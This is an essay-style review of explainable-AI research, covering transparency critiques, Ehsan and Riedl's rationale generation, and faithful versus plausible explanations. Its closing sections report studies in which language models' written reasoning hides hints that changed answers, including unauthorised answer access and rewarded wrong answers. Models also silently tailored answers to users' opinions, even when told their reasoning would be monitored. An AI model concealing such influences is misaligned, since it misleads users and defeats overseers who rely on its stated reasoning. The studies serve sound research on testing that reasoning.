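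*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) traces the belief that people can govern a system once they can see inside it back at least to the Enlightenment, and gives ten reasons why it may fail. Some concern the information itself. An organisation can disclose so much that nobody finds the incriminating page. Published code shows a system at one moment, and the system may change the following week. Engineers with full access to a system may still be unable to explain why it goes wrong, as happened when image-recognition software mislabelled photographs of Black people. Understanding a complex system usually takes some experimenting as well as seeing its parts.

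The other reasons concern people and institutions. Disclosure leaves individuals to read, compare and judge the information themselves, while professionals protect their expertise from outsiders. Disclosure can also expose vulnerable people to harm. It may change nothing if those it embarrasses are powerful enough to ignore it, which Ananny and Crawford think has been true of companies that trade in personal data. They add that there is little good evidence that transparency builds trust, and that debates about transparency easily become a choice between total secrecy and total openness.

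Ananny and Crawford want people to examine the institutions and practices around a system's code as well as the code itself. *Transparent to whom* (2018) similarly argues that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience. Disclosure can still be useful under both arguments. An auditor checking the hospital's sentence would need access to the network, even though the patient would not.

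In *Explanation and Trust*, Pieters (2010) relates the same distinction to trust, using the word more narrowly than Mayer and colleagues do. Following the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, Pieters says people trust something when they decide to rely on it after weighing the risks and alternatives. They have confidence in it when they rely on it without considering risks or alternatives, as most of us rely on the electricity supply.

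An explanation-for-trust describes how a system works in enough detail for people to compare it with other options. An explanation-for-confidence gives reasons why the system or its output is acceptable, without revealing how the system works. Pieters's main example is electronic voting. Telling voters that a machine has passed an accreditation test may give them confidence, but for trust they need an account of how it protects their votes. Publishing the source code would give the most detailed account, but Pieters notes that it would not explain anything to the general public.

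Pieters expects users of advisory programs, such as those that suggest a diagnosis, to ask first why the advice is good, and to ask how the program reached it only when they suspect an error. Giving a full record of the program's reasoning to someone who wanted a short reason may even reduce their confidence.

Pieters argues that the right kind of explanation depends on whether people have a choice. British trials offered several ways to vote, so voters needed an explanation-for-trust. Dutch voters had to use the method their local authority had picked, so Pieters thinks it was sensible for the government to aim for confidence. I doubt that this follows, since people who cannot opt out have at least as much reason to know the risks. Dutch voters also had a choice collectively, though not individually. The country went back to paper after a pressure group showed what was wrong with the machines.

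### What recent reviews counted

*Systematic Literature Review* (2025), which covers research on education, collected 15 definitions of explainable AI. Some describe it as a set of techniques, some as a type of AI, and one as "a movement, initiatives, and actions". The review calls all 15 distinct, though two have nearly identical wording.

*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 articles that reported user studies and compared the words in their definitions of "explanation", "explainability" and "XAI". "System", "decision", "model", "understand" and "user" were common in all three. "Transparency" (eight times) and "trust" (four times) appeared only in the keyword list for XAI. So some authors include trust in their definition of XAI, though not in their definition of an explanation. However, word counts can't show whether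 two definitions agree, because two authors who both write "understand" may have very different tests of understanding in mind.

Most technical papers on explainability don't attempt a precise definition. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what they were trying to achieve. The researchers checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88%. The 11% is therefore a rough figure, but even if 12% of the answers to this question were wrong and every error was a missed definition, the true share would be about 23%.

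In a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explainable AI methods, respondents named 40 different methods, and 15 said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation. That difficulty is partly a result of the missing definitions, since nobody can check whether a method has succeeded until someone says what it was for.

Other recent papers still report the problem Lipton described. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) calls the definition of explainability overloaded, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* says interpretability remains ill-defined.

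### Language models that explain themselves

Language models can now discuss their own answers in ordinary prose, and researchers have broadened the old terms to cover this rather than replacing them. For example, Moshkovitz and colleagues class chain-of-thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out to reach an answer, as a post-hoc explanation. Although this reasoning comes before the answer, they call it "post-hoc" because they use the term for any method of explaining a model that isn't interpretable by design.

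They put mechanistic interpretability, which analyses the computations inside a network, in the same class. "Interpretability" therefore now refers to a large body of research on the models that Rudin would call uninterpretable. Mechanistic interpretability was the topic of 19% of the papers in their survey, slightly more than the 18% on saliency maps and similar methods.

Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, propose the term "Explanatory AI" for AI that answers "Why does this make sense?" rather than "How did the algorithm decide?", which they see as the question explainable AI answers. They imagine a system that recommends changing a patient's dose and justifies this with scores, such as +0.12 for age and +0.15 for kidney function. The scores may help an engineer check the model, but a clinician wants to know why the change makes medical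 sense. Meske and colleagues would have a generative model explain that.

The new term separates two useful things, but does so by narrowing the old term, since DARPA's programme was for end users from the start. It also conflicts with *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), which assigns "how" to interpretability and "why" to explainability. Part of the problem is that "why" can mean either what led the model to its recommendation or what reason a clinician has to accept it. A language model can write a fluent answer to the second question without any information about the first.

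### Is one definition needed?

Lipton asked each paper to choose a definition and show that its model meets it, rather than asking the field to adopt a single one. Moshkovitz and colleagues similarly want researchers to specify what they are explaining and to whom, precisely enough that an experiment could prove them wrong. They disagree that definitions can wait just because deep learning succeeded long before anyone had a theory of it. They argue that deep learning had accuracy scores to show that it was improving, whereas explanation research has no clear measure of progress.

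Their best example of a well-defined aim is the counterfactual explanation. For a case *x* and a model *f*, the method looks for the most similar case *x′* that gets a different output:

*minimise distance(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)*

Anyone with access to the model can check the answer by running the model on *x′*. Researchers arrived at this without first agreeing on what "explainable" means.

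The formula still leaves out the audience and the purpose, which affect what counts as a good explanation. Suppose the hospital's network would have selected a patient for a visit if they were ten years older. A patient can't act on that, so a method meant for patients should exclude changes of age. But an auditor looking for age discrimination would want that result. A definition broad enough for both would have to drop the condition that makes the explanation useful to either of them, which is a good reason for researchers to stop looking for a single definition.

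Besides the audience and purpose, authors need to say whether they are explaining the training, the whole model or a single output, and whether the explanation has to be faithful. If they specified only the audience and purpose, a false explanation would be acceptable whenever it reassured patients and was meant to do so. Moshkovitz and colleagues think an explanation usually has to be faithful, with exceptions such as when a user only wants to know whether to rely on an output.

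Laws and contracts have a greater need for a fixed definition, because the parties must be able to tell whether a system complies. Official bodies have written several. But if the hospital's contract asked only for "explainable" software, the supplier could deliver either the published tree or the secret network and cite a respectable paper to justify it. The hospital would do better to require a reason that patients can understand and that its own staff can confirm by rerunning the model.

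## What do Ehsan and Riedl count as a good explanation?

In their 2019 work, Upol Ehsan and Mark Riedl, who worked together at Georgia Tech, considered an explanation good if it was a plain sentence that made a system's action seem sensible to someone without technical training. It did not have to describe how the system decided, so people did not need to be able to check it by rerunning the model. From 2020 they also wanted explanations to help people act, and sometimes to make them doubt the system.

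### Which paper the citation means

"Ehsan and Riedl (2019)" usually refers to "On Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI systems". The *Workshop Program* on human-centred machine learning at CHI 2019, a large human-computer interaction conference, lists it under their two names. It is a position paper and the wrong source to cite for the experiments, which Ehsan and colleagues had reported two months earlier in *Automated Rationale Generation*.

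Ehsan's article in The Gradient credits a diagram of users' perceptions to a 2019 paper by Ehsan and Riedl, but the matching entry in its references is *Human-centered Explainable AI* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2020). That 2020 paper makes their wider argument that designers must consider who will receive an explanation and where that person works. *Expanding Explainability* (Ehsan, Liao and others, 2021) proposes showing users what their colleagues did with an AI's advice.

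### How a program learns to give reasons

For Ehsan and colleagues, a rationale justifies an action by giving the kind of reason a person might have had for it. People can explain themselves to each other without knowing what their neurons are doing. The team argues that a program could do the same if it learned from people how to put reasons into words. The team had used the term "rationalization" in an earlier paper but later avoided it, partly because it can suggest making excuses.

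The comparison with people is incomplete. People can question an employee who gives a doubtful reason, but users of this system could not reject a rationale or ask for a different one. The team lists this as one of the system's limitations.

The researchers worked with *Frogger*, a game in which the player moves a frog through traffic and across floating logs to the far side of a river. For a first version, which Ehsan and Riedl describe in the 2020 paper, 12 players gave reasons for 225 moves. The researchers used these reasons to write a grammar that produced artificial sentences for training. They called the resulting rationales accurate, but in their test they counted a rationale as accurate if its wording closely matched the grammar's sentence for the same situation.

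For the 2019 version, 60 people played a modified game that paused for ten seconds after every move while they said aloud why they had made it. Speech-recognition software transcribed their reasons, and after the game the players stepped through a replay and corrected the text. This gave the researchers more than 2,000 moves with reasons, and they used the text without cleaning it further. Some recognition errors evidently survived. In one published rationale, the frog will jump off "if the law goes to the right of the screen", where "law" must be a misheard "log".

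The researchers then treated explanation as a translation problem. They used an encoder-decoder network, a design common in machine translation, which reads one sequence and writes another. The input is a row of symbols for what is on the board, followed by the frog's position, its latest move and the number of lives left. The encoder turns this row into numbers. The decoder uses them to choose words one at a time, giving some parts of the input more weight than others. If X is the input and y₁ to yₘ are the words, the probability of a whole sentence is

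*P(y₁, …, yₘ | X) = P(y₁ | X) × P(y₂ | y₁, X) × … × P(yₘ | y₁, …, yₘ₋₁, X)*

Training adjusts the network so that the players' sentences become more probable. X contains the move but nothing about the calculation that led to it, so the network learns what a human player would be likely to say after such a move. Because the method doesn't use the calculation, it is easy to attach to almost any game-playing program, but two programs that make the same move for different reasons will get the same rationale. Ehsan and colleagues accept giving up an accurate view of the decision to get a quick, readable answer, and they suggest adding other kinds of explanation where users need more.

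They trained two versions of the network. The focused-view version takes in a window of 7 × 7 squares around the frog, which was enough for a game-playing program to learn the game well. It explained one move to the right by citing the cars to the left and in front. The complete-view version takes in the whole board, and it explained the same move as a way to be more central and have more time to react to traffic from either side. To keep this version from learning coincidences, the researchers replaced each square with a dummy value with 20% probability. In the 2020 paper, Ehsan and Riedl acknowledge that complete-view rationales can draw on information that the game-playing program isn't using.

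### How 128 people rated the reasons

To find out whether people found the rationales plausible, Ehsan and colleagues showed 128 participants five videos, each of a single move. Three rationales accompanied each video:

- a random one, picked by chance from everything the 60 players had said;
- one from the network, which was focused-view for half the participants and complete-view for the other half;
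- an exemplary one, which three researchers had unanimously chosen as the best human reason for that move.

Each participant rated 15 rationales on four criteria, using a five-point scale of agreement. The criteria were whether the rationale made them confident in the character's ability to do its task, looked as if a human had made it, adequately justified the action, and helped them understand why the agent behaved as it did.

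Both versions of the network scored higher than the random rationales on all four measures, and the exemplary human rationales scored higher than both versions. The random rationales were easy to beat because a sentence about logs makes no sense when the frog is in traffic. The researchers call this baseline low and say that beating it shows only that the network's output isn't nonsense. A harder comparison would have been a sentence that fitted the scene but gave the wrong reason for the move.

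Both groups saw the same exemplary rationales, but the group that saw them next to complete-view rationales rated them lower than the group that saw them next to focused-view ones. The researchers think people were probably comparing the three rationales on the screen. If so, the scores don't measure how convincing a rationale would be on its own, which is how most users would see it.

According to the paper, the moves participants watched came from human players, and the researchers fed them into the network to get the rationales, although Georgia Tech announced that spectators had watched the AI agent play. Participants were therefore rating reasons for decisions that no AI had made. This doesn't matter much if the question is whether the rationales sound plausible. But when participants said they were confident in the character, their confidence couldn't be checked against a program's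 skill, because no program was choosing the moves.

The study measured only perceptions. The statement about understanding, for example, measured whether participants felt that they understood. The researchers could have tested actual understanding by asking participants to predict the agent's next move, much as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to guess the apartment prices a model would predict.

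### Why people liked some reasons more than others

Participants had to explain their ratings in writing. The researchers sorted these comments and settled on five components that influenced the scores.

| Component | What the rationale does | Ratings it influenced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contextual accuracy | Correctly describes the relevant events in the game | Confidence, justification, understandability |
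| Intelligibility | Reads coherently and with few errors | Confidence, human-likeness |
| Awareness | Shows a grasp of the game's rules and surroundings | Confidence, justification |
| Relatability | Puts the reason in a way that people recognise as their own | Human-likeness, understandability |
| Strategic detail | Shows foresight and planning | Confidence, human-likeness |

Participants interpreted some components in opposite ways. A few took spelling mistakes as a sign that a human had written the sentence, while others thought only a human could write without errors. Planning ahead seemed human to some and mechanical to others.

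Contextual accuracy is the only component that requires anything to be true, and it requires only that the rationale describe the board correctly. A rationale can correctly mention a truck on the left even if the program ignored the truck.

Some participants judged whether a rationale helped them understand the agent by its relatability, that is, whether they would have given the same reasons themselves. This test may be sensible for another person's moves, but a program can reach the same move in a very different way from a person. The rationale that feels most familiar may then be the most misleading.

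The components also come only from what people reported. The researchers did not vary each component separately, so the study can't show how much more confident people would become if, say, a rationale contained more strategic detail.

### Why most people chose the longer reasons

Another 65 people compared the two versions of the network directly, again with the same moves. They said which style made them more confident in the agent, and which they would want from a companion robot that had just made a mistake or done something unexpected but not wrong.

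| Question | Focused view | Complete view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence in the agent | 15 | 48 |
| After a mistake | 17 | 46 |
| After unexpected behaviour | 18 | 45 |

Each row adds up to 63, so the counts leave out two participants. All three majorities are statistically significant. The robot questions were hypothetical, though, and people may want something different from a real robot that has just made a mistake.

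Participants who chose the complete view said it showed the full reasoning. One thought that knowing the agent's plans would let people catch mistakes before they happened. After a failure, most cared more about detail than good grammar. Some of the minority who preferred the focused view found it easier to work out what had gone wrong one step at a time. The researchers conclude that the best length depends on the situation. They suggest a companion robot could give short reasons most of the time and switch to detailed ones when it fails or surprises its user.

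Participants also drew conclusions about the agent's ability. One wrote that the agent with the shorter rationales "thinks more simply and is prone to mistakes". But both sets of rationales accompanied identical moves by human players. The only difference was how much of the board the sentence-writing network could see.

### From a single user to an organisation

Ehsan and Riedl used the name "human-centered explainable AI" in 2020 for an approach that starts with the people who need an explanation. One reason was that, in the *Frogger* comments, people familiar with computing seemed to differ from others in what gave them confidence and what they could understand. The other was that *Frogger* involves one person and one machine, while a recommendation at work usually affects several people.

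Their example is an engineer who rents computing capacity for a company. Renting too little may crash the company's service, and renting too much wastes money. An AI recommends an amount and justifies it with figures on past use. The engineer still has to answer to colleagues if the recommendation is wrong, so Ehsan and Riedl ask whether it would help to see that those colleagues had endorsed the recommendation. They propose an experiment in which only one group sees such endorsements. They would again measure how confident people are in acting on the advice, so the experiment would not show whether people rent the right amount.

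Ehsan and Riedl use critical technical practice, a method they borrow from the AI researcher Phil Agre. Researchers identify an assumption that guides their field, look for what it leads the field to neglect, and build technology around that instead. Ehsan and Riedl challenge the assumption in explainable AI that explainability is a property of the model. They suggest it might lie partly or wholly in the person interpreting the model.

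In the article for The Gradient, Ehsan describes applying this method at a technology company. The company had built an AI system to help security analysts manage firewalls, particularly network ports that someone had opened and forgotten to close. The system was accurate and explained its recommendations, but hardly anyone used it. The team's director assumed the system needed better models and rationales, and hired Ehsan to provide them.

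After interviewing, surveying and observing the people involved, Ehsan concluded that the problem was accountability. Only the analysts could lose their jobs over a wrong recommendation from the AI. They also had no legitimate way to contest its recommendations, so they ignored them. They wanted a record of what colleagues, who shared that risk, had done with similar recommendations. Ehsan writes that "engagement shot through the roof" once the company added a version of this record.

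The case is an anecdote. The article omits the company's name, the number of analysts, how often they used the system before and after, and whether anything else changed. Analysts had also taken part in design sessions, which could have made them more willing to use the result. Higher engagement wouldn't show that they closed the right ports. The case is still a useful warning to designers, because explaining how the system works wouldn't have changed who took the blame.

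### Social transparency

Ehsan calls this kind of record social transparency. It shows who did what with the AI's earlier recommendations, when they did it and why. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2024) illustrates it with Aziz, a salesperson whose software recommends a price for a client. The software lists the factors it considered, including sales targets, costs and what other clients paid. Aziz offers the recommended price, but the client finds it too high and walks out.

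With social transparency, Aziz would have seen that more than 65% of colleagues had rejected the software's recommended price. Jess, a director, would have explained in a note that budget cuts during the pandemic were the reason for selling at a loss. The software's list of factors could be correct and still omit these cuts, which might have come after the software was trained. This record of colleagues' decisions would also work with a completely opaque system, because it requires no access to the model.

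It is debatable whether the record explains the AI. Ehsan and Riedl want to explain the people and the software together. Jess's note helps explain why this client might refuse, but not why the software recommended this price. Aziz may well care more about the client, but someone checking the software for errors would need to know the reason for its recommendation.

The evidence for social transparency is weaker than later summaries suggest. In 2021, Ehsan, Liao and colleagues interviewed 29 users and practitioners about an imagined system and concluded that social transparency could "potentially" calibrate trust. In 2024, Ehsan and Riedl wrote that the same research had found that social transparency helped people calibrate their trust. Interviews about an imagined system can show only what people expect to find helpful, so "potentially" is more accurate. A record of colleagues' choices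 could also spread their mistakes. If most of them had rejected good prices out of habit, Aziz would have seen the same 65%.

### Explanations that people can act on

By 2024, Ehsan and Riedl had made "actionability" their measure of success. An explanation is actionable if it helps people make more informed choices, such as changing what they ask the system, contesting a decision, or knowing when not to use the system. This test is more demanding than the *Frogger* ratings, because an explanation can seem human, justified and easy to understand without giving its reader any way to act on it.

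They apply the test to language models, starting with their own experience. Early in 2023, ChatGPT summarised one of their papers and made up the authors' names and the publication details. It also gave the paper's framework three dimensions, "social, technical, and cultural", when it had only the first two. Ehsan, a co-author, nearly missed the extra dimension. Language models have improved a great deal since, but the example shows how hard it is, even for an expert, to notice a plausible error. Ehsan and Riedl doubt that learning what makes a particular artificial neuron respond would help a student using ChatGPT for homework, who needs to know whether to believe the answer.

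For this they suggest breaking a question into smaller ones that the student can check more easily. If the model gets the smaller questions wrong, the student has a reason to doubt its answer to the original. They present this as a development of rationale generation, since both methods work from a system's inputs and outputs without examining its internals. Unlike a *Frogger* rationale, which gives people a reason to accept a move, the smaller questions give the student a chance to detect the model's mistakes.

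*Inside the project to make AI explainable for all*, Northeastern University's profile of Ehsan, credits rationale generation with allowing models like ChatGPT to reason aloud. This gives rationale generation too much credit, because a language model can write out reasoning on its way to its own answer, whereas the *Frogger* network was a separate program that generated explanations for moves another player had already made.

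Ehsan and Riedl also recommend showing users a system's "seams", the places where its designers' assumptions don't match the conditions of use. They compare this to a map of the spots in a house where the wifi doesn't reach. For example, a system trained on data from North America may fail in South Asia, and users who know where the data came from can be more careful. To find seams, a design team imagines how the system could go wrong, asks what the designers would have to do to cause that failure, and then decides which seams to reveal to users. In a design study, 43 people who use AI in practice found that this process exposed a system's blind spots and gave them an idea of where to start investigating. Like the interviews on social transparency, the study gathered participants' opinions of an idea.

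### Does designing for acceptance reward persuasion?

Researchers who study human-centred explanation are still dissatisfied with how the field evaluates its work. In *Operationalizing Human-Centered Perspectives in Explainable AI*, Ehsan, Wintersberger and colleagues (2021) complained that the field concentrated on algorithms and left users' needs unmet. More recently, *"Good" XAI Design* criticises frameworks for evaluating explanations because they often stress technical properties over what users perceive and value. The 87 members of the public in its study valued comprehensibility most.

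Hughes, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Design Principles for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, review the principles that researchers have proposed and note that more papers have offered them as the field has grown. But researchers lack a common way to test whether these principles work. Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025), in *Explainability in Focus*, report that a seminar of researchers and practitioners called for standardised measures and reusable experiment designs.

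Asking users more often won't be enough if the questions are only about what they like. Suppose a company has two delivery robots, one that plans its whole route and one that considers only the next turn. The company trains a rationale generator for each and keeps the sentences that make viewers most confident. The *Frogger* participants favoured signs of foresight, so both generators would probably learn to produce rationales about planning ahead. The second robot's rationales would then be more persuasive because they were false, and its users would see less reason to watch it at junctions.

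Ehsan and colleagues did not build such a system, because they did not train their network on ratings. But they adapted their rating questions partly from models of technology acceptance, which try to explain why people adopt a new technology. They also presented their findings as a guide to adjusting the style of rationales, for instance to make a companion robot more relatable and so keep its users engaged. A designer who followed that advice could increase engagement without improving the robot or informing its users any better.

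Ehsan and Riedl raised much of this objection themselves in 2020. They still thought that encouraging people to find explanations plausible and accept them was a viable way to build trust, but they asked whether it should be the only way. A tool for detecting fake news might do better to provoke reasonable scepticism. If AI decides the order in which a hospital's radiologists see cases, an explanation that always encourages them to accept the order could lead them to overlook an emergency patient. Ehsan and Riedl left it to future research to work out how to evaluate an explanation that is meant to make people reflect.

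Their later test, actionability, only partly resolves the objection, because a false reason can be easy to act on. If a bank blames a refusal on a missed payment, the applicant can start paying on time even if the real cause was their postcode. The action will be informed only if the explanation is true of whatever the person is trying to change.

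## Does a convincing explanation show how the system decided?

An explanation can convince people and still be wrong about how a system decided. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process behind the model's prediction. If a bank blames a refusal on a missed payment when the cause was the applicant's postcode, its explanation is plausible but unfaithful.

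Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a program like the one that produced the *Frogger* rationales, which were never meant to be faithful. The program learns from explanations that people wrote, so its own explanations may not accurately describe how the model decided. A faithful explanation can also fail to convince people. If a hospital accurately reported that its X-ray network had relied on the word "portable", many patients would assume the report was a mistake.

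A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give a judge reading a prediction about reoffending, because the judge will take it for the model's reasoning. Asking judges what they think of the explanation wouldn't reveal the problem because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation.

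Better decisions by users don't prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the model more when the highlighting looked sensible, so they would make fewer mistakes, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with how the model decided.

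### Why a matching stand-in can give the wrong reason

Suppose a bank's neural network refuses everyone in one postcode and approves everyone else. Unlike the loan formula used earlier, it ignores missed payments. Nobody at the bank can interpret the network, so the bank looks for a simple rule that reproduces the network's decisions on 1,000 past applicants. The bank settles on "refuse anyone who missed a payment in the past year".

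| | Missed a payment | Missed no payments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lives in the postcode | 170 (network refuses) | 30 (network refuses) |
| Lives elsewhere | 40 (network approves) | 760 (network approves) |

The rule agrees with the network about the 170 people who live in the postcode and missed a payment, and about the 760 who live elsewhere and didn't miss one. That is 93% agreement, but the rule gives the wrong reason for every result, including the 930 it gets right.

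Closer agreement between the rule and the network wouldn't fix this. If everyone in the postcode had missed a payment and nobody elsewhere had, the rule would match the network on all 1,000 applicants, but its reason would still be false. The bank would find out only when it got a different kind of applicant, such as someone from the postcode who had never missed a payment.

Rudin describes a real dispute of this kind over COMPAS, a secret tool for predicting rearrest. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model that predicted COMPAS scores partly from race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a model that uses race could imitate one that uses only those two factors. COMPAS may not use race, though its scores could still differ by race because of those correlations. Rudin would call models like ProPublica's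 "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

### Changing the cited factor

The usual way to test an explanation is to change the factor it cites and run the model again. If the bank deleted the missed payments of the 170 refused applicants who had them, the network would still refuse every one, but it would approve them all if the bank changed their postcode instead. Jacovi and Goldberg describe similar tests for explanations that rank parts of a text by importance. Researchers erase the highest-ranked parts and expect the output to change, or erase the lowest-ranked parts and expect it to stay the same.

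*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automated this kind of test for language models. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program containing the function randomNum(max, min). It gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, but the code returns values from 2 to 11. To test whether the names "max" and "min" had caused the error, an investigating agent renamed them "a" and "b". The error appeared in 26 of 30 responses before the change and in 1 of 30 afterwards.

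A test like this can miss a cause if another cause would lead to the same decision. Suppose the bank's network refuses anyone who lives in the postcode and also anyone who has missed three payments. If both apply to an applicant, changing only one leaves the refusal in place, so the bank could conclude that neither mattered. The bank would have to change both together to see an effect.

Erasing a key word can also change the output simply because the resulting sentence is unlike anything in the model's training data. Some outputs change for no apparent reason, as when a small rewording changes the name of a story's heroine from Sarah to Anna. Karvonen and colleagues filter out cases like this, along with edits that change several things at once.

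Even when the cited factor did affect the decision, the explanation may have left out a more important one. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, imagine a bank that tells a woman she would have got a loan with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a smaller request. Rerunning the model would confirm this, but the bank has deliberately left out that she would also have got the loan if she were a man.

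Jacovi and Goldberg expect that nearly every explanation method will fail on some input, because any explanation simplifies the model. They therefore want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a particular task or kind of input, and to decide whether that is good enough for the purpose. A method might be reliable for film reviews but not for medical questions.

### Should high-stakes decisions use only interpretable models?

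Rudin proposes using interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. If the bank had used a rule list, anyone could have seen that it used the postcode. Rudin also doubts that opaque models are more accurate, and sees problems when people have to work with both an opaque model and a separate explanation.

A judge may know that a crime was much worse than the charge suggests, but can't tell how far to adjust a risk score without knowing what went into it. If a second model is used to explain the first, engineers have to look for faults in both. Complicated models also give people more chances to make mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of the 130 or so facts that COMPAS needs, the chance of at least one error on a form is 1 − 0.99^130, or about 73%.

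Some explanations also contain too little information to be useful. Rudin shows two saliency maps for a photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps look almost the same, and neither shows why the highlighted parts count as evidence for its label.

Jacovi and Goldberg reply that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until somebody tests it. Many researchers had treated attention weights, which show how much a network draws on each word, as a built-in explanation. Later experiments cast doubt on whether the weights were faithful to how the network decided. This is a good reason to be wary of networks with one readable part. The concern applies much less to Rudin's short rule lists, where the rules are the whole calculation, though people can still misread them.

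Interpretable models are harder to build for language. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) agree that building interpretable models is promising. They describe language models trained so that most of their connections are zero, which makes the remaining ones easier to trace. But these models perform worse for their size, so they would have to be much larger to match an ordinary model, which isn't practical yet.

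Rudin accepts that some high-stakes decisions might need a black box, but had not come across such a decision by 2018. Before buying an opaque model for loan or bail decisions, where the data fit in a table, a bank or court should at least have to show that an interpretable model does worse. But nobody can yet offer a hospital an interpretable replacement for a chatbot.

### Do language models report what decided their answers?

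Chatbots often write out a chain-of-thought on the way to an answer. It looks like an explanation, and may contain every step of a calculation in good English. Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed early on that it can leave out what decided the answer. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Turpin's team arranged the examples in a prompt so that the correct option always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter for a new question even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The written reasoning never mentioned the pattern and contained detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

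In 2025, Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. The researchers added a hint to a multiple-choice question and checked whether it changed the model's answer. If it did, they checked whether the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning. Some hints were fairly innocent, such as a note that a Stanford professor had indicated an answer. In others, the researchers told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the answer and could decide whether to use it.

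Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. For the more worrying kinds of hint, such as unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't fully explain the omissions.

Anthropic then trained Claude on hard maths and coding problems to make it rely more on its written reasoning. The reasoning mentioned hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to do this more than 99% of the time, but in most test scenarios their reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

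These were artificial quizzes, and Anthropic tested models from only two developers. The questions were also easy enough that the models could answer them without writing out their reasoning. On a harder task, a model might have to write down the information it was using to reach the answer.

Training a model to reason seems to help. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reports that R1 described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without that training. Anthropic's figure for R1 was 39%, which suggests that the result also depends on how researchers run the test.

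The newest results vary even more. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with Anthropic's six types of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged its influence between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time across models. The developer and training method predicted this rate better than model size did. In a companion paper, Young (2026) scored the same 10,276 responses in three ways, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Readers can therefore learn little about a model from a single percentage unless they also know the hints and the scoring method.

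Young also searched for keywords that acknowledged the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suspects that the models suppress the information, but the answers may omit it because they are usually shorter than the reasoning. Either way, a user who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

AI agents also pick up information from emails and documents, which tests that plant a hint in the user's message don't cover. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models questions on matters such as a county vote about resettling Afghan refugees, along with evidence of the user's opinions. The evidence came either in the user's message or from a tool, and was either a plain summary or raw material such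 as emails.

The researchers counted how often models stated in their reasoning that they had decided to tailor the answer to the user's opinions. Passing mentions of those opinions didn't count. All 15 models stated such a decision less often when the evidence came from a tool rather than a message, and less often when they had to infer the opinions from raw material. The difference between messages and tools ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably eliminate this difference.

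*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports the same problem in ordinary questions without planted cues. Barez and colleagues give an example of this kind of error. A model's reasoning might state that the longest side of a triangle is 16, then use the correct length, 13, in the next step without noting the change. The correct number must have come from something outside the written steps.

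A model's stated reasoning is therefore a claim about how it reached its answer, and it needs testing like any other explanation. Many researchers do not test it. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought reasoning and found that 21.7% based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the reasoning was faithful. Among the 35 medical papers, the figure was 40%.

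### Can an incomplete account still be useful?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply to an earlier version of Barez and colleagues' paper. They argue that hint tests confuse an incomplete account with a false one. A language model carries out many calculations at once, so any readable account of them has to leave most out. The model's written reasoning might omit the hint and still describe other things that affected the answer.

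To check, they took responses that failed the hint test and replaced the written reasoning with three dots. For one small model and one type of hint, this changed the answer in 60% of cases, so the reasoning had contributed to those answers. The share was much lower for some other models. They also let models answer the same question repeatedly. Within 16 attempts, one model mentioned a professor's hint at least once in nearly 90% of cases. Extra attempts made little difference for hints hidden in metadata or visual marks.

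Zaman and Srivastava are right that a missing hint doesn't make the rest of the reasoning false, but most users read only one answer, not sixteen. What an explanation leaves out also matters more than how much it leaves out. An explanation of the bank's refusal could omit thousands of calculations without misleading anyone, but omitting the postcode would mislead people.

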